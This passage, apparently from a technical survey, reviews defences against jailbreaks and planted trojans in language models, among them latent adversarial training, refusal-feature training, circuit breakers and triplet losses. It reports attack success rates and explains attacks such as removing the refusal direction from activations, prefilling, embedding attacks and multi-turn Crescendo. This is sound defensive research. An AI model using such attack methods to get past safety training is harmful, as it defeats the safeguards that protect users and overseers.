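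Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted attack instead. They give the adversary a specific harmful response $\tilde{y}_i$, and it looks for the perturbation that makes this response most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

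The trainer then holds $\delta_i^{*}$ fixed and lowers the loss on the good response $y_i$.

The two adversaries can choose different edits. Suppose the model has three possible responses to a harmful request, and only two edits lie within the radius:

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Edit A | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Edit B | 40% | 55% | 5% |

The untargeted adversary picks edit A because the loss on the refusal is 2.3 under edit A and 0.9 under edit B. The model then learns to stop producing nonsense, which was not the dangerous failure. The targeted adversary picks edit B. The untargeted adversary's advantage is that developers can use it without knowing what the failure looks like.

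Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT reduced general performance less and was about as robust, or slightly less robust, against most attacks. It was much less robust against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Both attacks aim at a particular harmful opening, so this result is roughly what we would expect from the example.

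### Layers, distances and positions

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by testing. On a 24-layer text classifier, they set the radius to a fixed proportion of the activations' length so that the layers were comparable. They got the best results at layer 3. For the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, they perturbed layer 4. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, and settled on four spaced evenly through the network, which for jailbreaks were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

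The edit at each of the four layers has its own radius, but the edits combine. A language model adds each layer's output to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries earlier edits forward. If the layers in between left the edits unchanged, four edits of length ε in the same direction would add up to 4ε. Real layers stretch some changes and shrink others, so the region the adversary searches at layer 30 is not a ball of radius ε around the original activation, and its extent is hard to state.

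The perturbation radius has no natural scale, and Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to interpret or to choose on principle. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 at four layers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at the embeddings and three layers. The larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger adversary, because a distance of 2 may be large at one layer and negligible at another.

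Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a ball is an odd shape for the region. Casper and colleagues let the adversary move each neuron further if its value normally varies more, and found no clear difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar rescaling while training a model to forget a topic, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Casper's team also clips the perturbed activations, so their adversary searches only the part of the ball that lies inside a box.

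In targeted LAT, the adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt's positions. It computes its gradient with the harmful response following the prompt, and the trainer then computes the loss with the refusal there instead. The prompt is the same in both cases, but the responses differ in wording and often in length, so an edit at the third token of one has no counterpart in the other. The adversary therefore never edits the activations of a response already under way. Prefilling changes those activations, so resistance to it has to come from generalisation.

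### Image and text classifiers with planted trojans

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in each model, fine-tuned it on clean data, and then measured its accuracy on ordinary inputs, its accuracy under kinds of attack left out of training, and how much the trojans had weakened. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed pixels for the image classifier and token embeddings for the text models. They also trained on random activation perturbations of the same length as LAT's, the control that the CAT and CAPO experiments lacked.

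Each method produced many models, trained with different perturbation radii and for different lengths of time. Some were more accurate on ordinary inputs and others were more robust, so the comparison uses the area under the curve of the best trade-offs each method reached. The figures below show how much more LAT improved this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Task | Attacks left out of training | Trojans |
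|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 68% | 68% for patch triggers, 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The image classifier was a ResNet-50, tested against 18 kinds of attack that no method had trained on. Every model on the curve of best trade-offs was trained with LAT, which beat random noise as well as pixel perturbations, so the search did contribute something. Training on pixel perturbations made most of the models less accurate under the new attacks than before. Four of the eight trojans were triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, and LAT weakened these far more than the alternative did. The other four were triggered by something that already occurs in photographs, and LAT had almost no advantage on them.

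The text classifier decided whether a passage described somebody being injured, and the held-out attacks were passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT gave the best balance between ordinary and robust accuracy, but random noise or embedding perturbations did better at other points on the trade-off curve. A gain of 1% is also small enough for the choice of layer to matter, and the researchers picked layers partly by their robust performance, so LAT had several attempts and the embedding method had only one.

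### Runs that strengthened a trojan

In the third experiment, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text and planted eight trojans, each a keyword followed by a memorised nonsense sentence. They then trained on 10,000 desirable examples with each kind of perturbation, and ran the whole experiment twice with different datasets.

LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, but embedding perturbations removed the same trojans better with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful replies. On both datasets, some runs entrenched a trojan, meaning the model became more likely to produce the planted sentence than before the clean-up.

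This happened with LAT, with embedding perturbations and with random noise, so the adversary is probably not the main cause. The researchers had planted the trojans in desirable examples, and further training on desirable text might have reinforced them. Sheshadri and colleagues later saw a trojan become more entrenched after fine-tuning without perturbations. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have had no way to notice, because the model kept behaving well on clean text.

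### Targeted training against jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The trainer minimises the sum of R2D2's toward and away losses, computed on the perturbed activations. The adversary minimises the same sum with the refusal and the harmful answer swapped. The trainer also minimises a term, computed without perturbations, that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless conversations close to the original model's.

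The table gives attack success on Llama-3-8B. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search over tokens, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
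| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Training included no jailbreak prompts, so the last five rows all measure kinds of failure the model had not trained on. Refusal training alone accounted for most of the drop in successful prefilling attacks, and LAT with embedding perturbations halved the number that still succeeded. Refusal training alone did not improve robustness to PAIR, but adding the perturbations did. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

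These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from LAT, because the last column combines it with perturbations of the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-2-7B with embedding perturbations alone. Prefilling succeeded on 27.7% of requests against the original Llama-2 and on 4.3% against the embedding-only version, so perturbing embeddings alone may explain much of the gain on Llama-3 too. Adding LAT made Llama-2 more robust on average across the attacks. Training took over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

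The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. On the original Llama-3, PAIR succeeded on 8.9% of requests according to the judge used in the table and on 54.0% according to HarmBench's. The first judge could also be too lenient, since the researchers estimated by hand that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false. In manual tests, they also found that their trained model still gave harmful instructions when asked about the subject as a question about school history.

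### Removing a trojan without knowing its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove trojans from five chat models from a competition. The organisers had planted a trojan in each model, so that a secret keyword made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained the models with and without LAT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The training data contained harmful responses from another source but not the keyword.

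A reward model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. For one of the trojans, the average score on prompts containing the keyword was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone had little effect on most of the trojans, and adding LAT helped with all five.

The paper describes this as successful removal, but the keyword still had an effect. The repaired model that scored 2.7 with its keyword scored 4.3 without it. For the trojan that was hardest to remove, the scores were 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it. When the researchers repeated the repair using approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed, the difference fell below one point for four of the five trojans but was still 3.4 for the hardest one. Knowing something about the trigger therefore helped, even though the adversary was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

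LAT cost at most one point of MMLU accuracy compared with DPO in nine of the ten repairs, and 2.3 points in the tenth.

The trojan results are better evidence about unseen failures than the jailbreak results, because the trigger was absent from the training data, whereas the jailbreak training data may have resembled the attacks. But the adversary's edits were still aimed at roughly the behaviour the trojan produced. In Casper's experiment, the adversary used no information about the trigger or the response, and the results were mixed. The evidence for LAT is therefore much stronger for known kinds of harm with unknown causes than for harms nobody has thought of.

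### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to the Harry Potter books and then to biology and computer-security material that could help somebody do harm. In each case the adversary perturbed activations to bring the knowledge back, and training suppressed that knowledge while the perturbation was applied.

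GPT-4 rated how much the model's completions revealed about the Harry Potter books. When the prompt included a plot summary, the model scored 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT, and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. LAT also lowered the score on questions in Spanish, from 0.038 to 0.012. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

The biology test was harder in one respect, because the model trained on documents but was tested on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent, which makes the documents less likely under the model, reduced accuracy on the questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. With LAT, accuracy fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

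The researchers then trained the model up to 20 times on two examples from the material it was supposed to forget. Accuracy rose to 63.0% after gradient ascent alone, slightly above the original model's, and to 55.4% after gradient ascent with LAT. Two examples contain too little biology to explain this recovery, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Averaged over both unlearning methods and both subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it.

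More extensive retraining removes even this advantage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit breaking, which redirects the activations that accompany unwanted text, to models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without LAT. The two versions performed about equally overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for biology, quickly restored the suppressed biology knowledge in both. LAT had made the knowledge harder to reach from a prompt but had not erased it, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

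### Replacing the search with one direction

LAT's adversary spends most of its computation on finding a perturbation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, skip the search and always make the same kind of edit. They build on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find the direction at a given layer, take the average activation at the end of many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

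$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the request. With $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$, the edit

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

removes whatever part of an activation points along this direction, and a model that would have refused often complies.

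Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks do something similar. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates all moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. When they reset the component along $\hat{r}$ to its usual value for harmful requests, all four attacks became much less successful. Their training method, ReFAT, therefore removes the direction from the activations of some harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the direction every four steps because the activations change as the model learns.

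They also describe the edit as close to the worst possible perturbation, but their test for this is weak. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions of the same length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the best of 99 would reach about 0.04. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the worst direction would therefore beat nearly all random ones, yet in a linear model it would do only a tenth as much damage as the worst. Comparing the refusal direction with one found by gradient search would have been a fairer test.

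ReFAT saves compute, though less than the paper reports. It needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, while LAT needs 11 of each, or about nine times as many passes in total. The paper reports that ReFAT uses 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but that figure counts only forward passes. Including backward passes reduces it to about 1,000.

| Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
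|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% |

The first three columns give attack success, averaged over three judges. ReFAT did best against PAIR, and LAT did best against GCG. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, with its own training data, so the table compares two finished models more than two methods. The third column favours ReFAT, which was trained on that attack.

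### A line segment compared with a ball

Suppose an activation has two components, the first along the refusal direction. A harmful request has the activation $(3, 1)$, and removing the refusal direction moves it to $(0, 1)$. A LAT adversary with radius 1 can search every point within one unit of $(3, 1)$, so the lowest refusal component it can reach is 2. ReFAT moves the activation three times as far, because the length of its edit depends on the request instead of a preset limit, but it covers only the points $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$.

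If a jailbreak produces the activation $(0.5, 1)$, that activation lies outside the ball and between ReFAT's two points. If the model's preference for refusing were a linear function of the activation, refusing at both points would prove that it refuses everywhere on the segment between them. Nothing guarantees this in a real network, so ReFAT, which trains only on the two points, relies on the network also refusing between them. If a jailbreak also changes the second number and produces $(0, 4)$, the activation is outside both the ball and the segment. When activations have 4,096 numbers instead of two, the ball extends a short way in every direction, while the segment extends a long way in only one.

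ReFAT's failures are consistent with this. When GCG still succeeded, Yu and colleagues noticed that its prompts often led the model to answer in another language or in slang, but they had calculated the refusal direction from instructions in ordinary English. They suggest using more varied instructions, which would add more segments.

The same picture helps explain why LAT gives so little protection against removal of the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack succeeded on 92.5% of harmful requests against the original Llama-3-8B and on 91.0% against a version trained with LAT, although LAT had cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 86.8% to 0%. The attack edits activations at every layer and position, including those of the response, whereas targeted LAT had searched only short distances from the prompt's activations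 at a few layers. The result shows that protection can drop sharply outside the region searched in training, but it is weak evidence about typed jailbreaks because the attack requires access to the model's internals.

Xie and colleagues propose DeepRefusal, which removes one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and positions during training. Many training examples also begin with a harmful answer that the model has to break off. After this training, an attack that removed the direction succeeded on only 0.2% of requests. When they recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attack succeeded on 75.8%. Yu and colleagues measured only 10.4% for ReFAT, but their attack removed a separate direction at each layer, as ReFAT does in training. Xie's attack removed a single direction everywhere, as DeepRefusal does. Each method may have done best against the kind of edit used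 in its training.

More frequent removal also makes the model more cautious. DeepRefusal refused 20.0% of harmless test requests when it never removed the direction, 28.5% when it removed it with probability 0.5, and 49.5% when it always removed it.

Refusal may depend on a single direction partly because of how developers write refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with one billion parameters and linked this dependence to refusals that all begin the same way. Training on more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove. CAT would be an obvious place to test varied openings because it trains on one fixed refusal sentence.

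### Adversaries without a fixed radius

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object that LAT assumes the states that matter lie within a ball. They instead use the model's own early layers as the adversary. First they train the middle third of the network to treat harmful instructions like harmless ones. Then they train the first third to turn the same instructions into new activations that bring the harmful behaviour back. They repeat these two steps. Every state in this search comes from a real prompt, though only in the altered network, and the search can reach any state the early layers can learn to produce.

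Easley and Farquhar tested the method on a trojan that made Gemma 2 9B write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The defenders didn't know the trigger, so they planted their own trojan with a similar effect and trained against that. The share of insecure code fell by 73.0 percentage points, to about the level of a model with no trojan, even in a programming language left out of training. Without the internal adversary, it fell by only 4.9 points. Easley and Farquhar did not run LAT on the same task. As in the trojan experiments with LAT, the defenders had to know what kind of harm to look for.

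Another way to test generalisation is to leave harmful material out of training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to statements about personality traits. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes how the adversary perturbs activations until the model agrees with an undesirable statement about itself, and how training then restores the disagreement. *Latent Personality Alignment* reports robustness comparable to ordinary LAT with a thousandth of the training examples. If this result holds up, a model can become resistant to harmful requests by training on activations that don't belong to any harmful request, and which activations the perturbation ball contains would matter less than what the model learns from being perturbed.

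## Representation rerouting

Latent adversarial training (LAT) has to find an edit that makes a model misbehave before it can train against that edit. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting, a training method that doesn't need this search. Zou and colleagues assume that a model writing harmful text passes through certain activations, whatever the prompt, and they train the model so that these activations point in a different direction. If the model then starts on a harmful answer, it usually breaks off into nonsense. They call this mechanism a circuit breaker.

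### Two datasets and a frozen copy

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers that comply with them, all written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains text the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations from UltraChat and harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous.

If a model already refuses harmful requests, as Llama-3-8B does, its activations on such a request may be those that precede a refusal. Training could then damage the refusals and miss the harmful activations. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the request from some examples and keep only the harmful answer. Without these examples, six attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, instead of 2.5%. The researchers also add refusals to the retain set. Leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable.

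Each text goes through two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen, and the other has small trainable matrices, called adapters, in layers 0 to 20. At layers 10 and 20, training compares the frozen copy's activation $a$ with the trained copy's activation $a'$ for the same text:

$$\underbrace{L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}\right)}_{\text{on harmful text}} \qquad \underbrace{L_r = \lVert a - a' \rVert_2}_{\text{on retained text}}$$

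The fraction in the first loss is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, so minimising it turns the harmful activation away from its original direction. The second loss holds the other activations in place. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

$$c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \quad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3, $α$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. The weight on rerouting falls from about 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on retention rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore begins by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on keeping the rest intact. The run takes 20 minutes on one graphics card.

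### The cosine penalty on two vectors

Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful text is $a = (3, 4)$. The rerouting loss depends on the trained copy's activation as follows:

| Trained copy's activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss pushes the activation until it is at a right angle to the original and then stops. It ignores the activation's length and doesn't specify a new direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors at a right angle to $a$ fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, and any of them satisfies the loss. The layers above 20 have no adapters, so they still work as they did with the original activations and process the new ones poorly. Zou and colleagues also tried to move harmful activations towards one fixed random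 direction, but on Llama-3 that training did not converge.

Suppose a harmless text has the activation $(4, 3)$. Its cosine with the harmful activation is 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the adapters rotated both activations clockwise by 90 degrees, the harmless one would land on $(3, -4)$, 7.07 away from its original position, and the retain loss would be large. The adapters therefore have to learn to change the harmful activation without changing the harmless one. The closer together the two are, the harder this is, and the more likely the model is to answer harmless requests with nonsense.

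### Training without an adversary

Rerouting computes its loss only at the activations that its sample texts produce, whereas LAT searches around each training activation. With 150 steps and batches of 16, rerouting uses at most 2,400 harmful texts. The activations it trains on are all reachable states, which can't be said of most points that LAT visits. But rerouting doesn't search for nearby activations where the redirection fails, so it doesn't produce even a searched region, as LAT does.

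Zou and colleagues nevertheless expect broad coverage. They argue that developers need not identify every input that could trigger a harmful output, because it is enough to cover a well-defined set of outputs. That argument needs three premises:

1. Harmful outputs share activations that training can recognise.
2. Any attack that obtains a harmful output has to produce those activations.
3. Redirecting the activations in the training sample also redirects the rest.

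### The original results

The table gives the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues measured for two models before and after rerouting. In the embedding attack, the adversary adds vectors to the prompt and optimises them without any limit on distance. In the activation attack, the adversary shifts hidden activations along a direction linked to refusal.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
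|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written templates | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilled reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation attack | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

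The training data contained no attack prompts, but the researchers chose training settings by testing against ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation set. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, averaged 31.7% on the same tests. The drop for prefilled replies is especially large, probably because rerouting trains on activations from harmful answers already in progress, which targeted LAT never edits. PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language, was the most successful text attack on both rerouted models.

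The models lost almost no general ability. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six other benchmarks fell by half a point. Llama-3 refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, well below R2D2's 10.6%.

Zou and colleagues also rerouted a model that reads images. An attacker who could alter the pixels obtained compliance with 91.0% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14.3% after. This continuous attack is more realistic than one on token embeddings, because anyone who had a copy of the model to optimise against could try it by uploading a picture.

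### Whether harmful outputs share recognisable activations

One can test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether the text is harmful. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the rerouting data and stopped the unmodified model whenever a probe flagged a token. The better probe cut average attack success on Llama-3 across five settings from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The 6.8% figure is optimistic because the attacks were not designed to fool the probe. Still, a probe could not do this well unless harmful answers had something in common.

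Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, trained similar probes that were 99.7% accurate on the original Llama-3 and 99.9% accurate on the rerouted version. They apparently split their data by token, so parts of one response could appear in the training and test sets, which would inflate these scores. The harmful and harmless texts also came from different sources, so the probes could partly be detecting the source.

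Harmful activations vary, however. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better to other categories than training on cybercrime. Developers therefore need training examples of each broad kind of harm they want to cover.

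### Whether every attack produces those activations

Zou and colleagues say that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicits it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a closely related claim with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers over several turns. They took five conversations that had succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3, kept the final harmful response fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. If the activations depended only on the output, the probe's classification should have stayed the same.

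As the model saw more of the conversation, the probe flagged fewer tokens of the same response as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the model saw two turns instead of one. With the full conversation, the response looked closer to harmless text than to harmful text. Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request raised the share of flagged tokens again. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the content of the context matters, not the number of turns.

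Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the probe, which they trained on single-turn text, may be reacting to something other than harm. That matters less for rerouting than for a theory of how models represent harm, because the adapters were trained on the same single-turn data and also failed on these five conversations.

In automated tests with ten harmful goals and 20 attempts at each, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 54.2% against the rerouted one. With so few attempts, a ten-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers found that the automatic judge's criteria for success sometimes differed from theirs, so they carried out the five conversations by hand. These results contradict the reason given for expecting the method to work against any attack, but not the measurements of Zou and colleagues, who had limited their claims to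 single-turn conversations.

### Whether redirecting samples redirects the rest

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, directly measured how well rerouting extends to variants of a harmful text. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers and made variants by randomizing capitalization and translating into five languages. For each request, they divided the distance rerouting had moved the activations of the least affected variant by the distance it had moved those of the original. A ratio of 1 would mean that rerouting moved every variant at least as far as the original, and a ratio near 0 would mean that it barely moved at least one variant compared with the original.

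For the circuit-breaker model, the average ratio was 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by angle. The redirection spreads to text that looks quite different, but at roughly half strength in the worst case. That may often be enough, since the multilingual attack used by Zou and colleagues succeeded on only 3.5% of requests against the rerouted Llama-3.

Unusual text can still get past rerouting. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates large numbers of gibberish suffixes. Against a rerouted Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded on none of 100 requests in one test set and 10 of 520 in another. The paper suggests that the successful suffixes produced activations unlike any in the rerouting data. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper doesn't include the comparison of activations that would confirm it.

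### Stronger attacks on the embeddings

Zou and colleagues used the embedding attack to represent the worst an attacker could do, so its low success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were important evidence for their method. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack on the two released models with stronger optimisation, and then sampled several responses for each request as well.

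| Evaluation | Mistral-7B with rerouting | Llama-3-8B with rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Stronger optimisation | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Stronger optimisation and repeated sampling | 100% | 100% |

The original figures measured how well one search had done, and a better search found many more failures in the same models. The attack also succeeded on every request against three models without rerouting, so rerouting made no measurable difference against an attacker this strong. The result doesn't show that rerouting makes a model weaker.

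Repeated sampling gives an automatic judge more chances to wrongly count an attack as successful. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of outputs by hand and concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the success rate. Results from Simko and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They ran their own embedding attack on the rerouted Llama-3 in six configurations and kept the most harmful response to each request. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests according to HarmBench's judge, but on only 29.3% according to StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness on a scale. They found that the HarmBench verdict often depends on the first few words, even if the rest is incoherent. This matters when testing rerouting, because rerouted models tend to begin a harmful answer and then become incoherent. Even so, the lower figure is about three times the original 9.6%.

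These results refute the claim that rerouted models are robust across the unrestricted embedding space. They don't show how robust the models are to text attacks, because the attacker could use vectors that match no token. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose users cannot edit embeddings, and consider it mostly relevant to models with public weights. They recommend it as a sanity check because, if a defence appears to survive an unlimited continuous attack, the attack was probably poor.

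### Stronger attacks in text

GCG had succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the rerouted Llama-3, but it tries only to make the model begin its response with one fixed sentence. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's token search but changed its objective to favour any response that a judge scores as harmful. This raised the success rate against the rerouted model from 2% to 23%. A variant reused the harmful responses that the new attack had elicited from the original Llama-3, and succeeded on 50% of the requests that had produced them.

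Many of these responses broke down into stuttering towards the end. When Simko and colleagues ran the attack on 80 requests, the success rate was 13.8% by HarmBench's judge and 3.8% by StrongREJECT. The circuit breaker evidently still damages many answers that count as successful jailbreaks, so an attacker who needs a complete, usable answer would succeed less often than the headline rate suggests.

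An attack that learns from its failures does far better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts against the defence, and it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. They say they checked by hand whether any of their attacks had exploited the scoring. They class circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of attacks, which is not quite accurate, because the rerouting data contains harmful answers rather than attack prompts. Their broader point still applies, which is that in image recognition, only training that optimises perturbations inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it optimised.

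### Adding a destination and an adversary

Later methods set a target for harmful activations. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduces RepBend, which pushes a model's activations away from unsafe ones and towards safe ones. RepBend measures distance instead of the angle used in rerouting. Because distance can grow without limit, training can diverge unless developers stop it in time. In tests by Simko and colleagues, the released RepBend model scored 49.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for the original Llama-3.

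Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss, which compares two distances instead of pushing one of them up:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(a', \bar{a}') - d(a', a) + m\big)$$

Here $\bar{a}'$ is the average of the trained model's harmful activations in the batch, $a$ is the original harmful activation, and $m$ is a margin. If the trained model's activation $a'$ is 3 units from the average and 5 from the original, and the margin is 4, the loss is 2. The loss reaches zero once $a'$ is at least 4 units closer to the average than to the original. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from that average. The circuit-breaker loss is a simplified special case.

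Another version adds an inner adversary during training, a small network inserted at a random layer that learns to restore harmful responses. This combines rerouting with the idea behind LAT. The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B under both judges.

| Defence | REINFORCE attack, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE attack, StrongREJECT | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
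|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with adversary | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The triplet loss probably contributes to the triplet models' advantage over the circuit-breaker model. The triplet models were also trained on different data, including jailbreak prompts, which could have explained the advantage. But when Simko and colleagues trained a model on that data with a loss close to the original circuit-breaker loss, it performed similarly to the circuit-breaker model.

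The benefit of the adversary is much less clear. Training with it lowered one embedding figure and raised the other. The model trained with it also let through three of 80 text attacks, compared with none for the model trained without it. The embedding tests used only 41 requests, and each of these differences amounts to only three or four requests. On this evidence, searching around the sampled activations adds little to a good loss function on the samples.

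### Multi-turn training and harmless requests

If rerouting misses multi-turn attacks because it was trained without multi-turn activations, adding multi-turn conversations to the training data should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *X-Boundary* and also measured how often the model refused harmless prompts chosen to sound risky.

| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (PHTest) |
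|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Rerouting with multi-turn data | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

The first three columns are attack success rates for multi-turn attacks. Crescendo's rate on the original model is about half what Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, so results from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Within this table, though, the new data made all three attacks much less successful. Rerouting's coverage seems to depend on its training samples, and developers can extend it once they know which samples to add.

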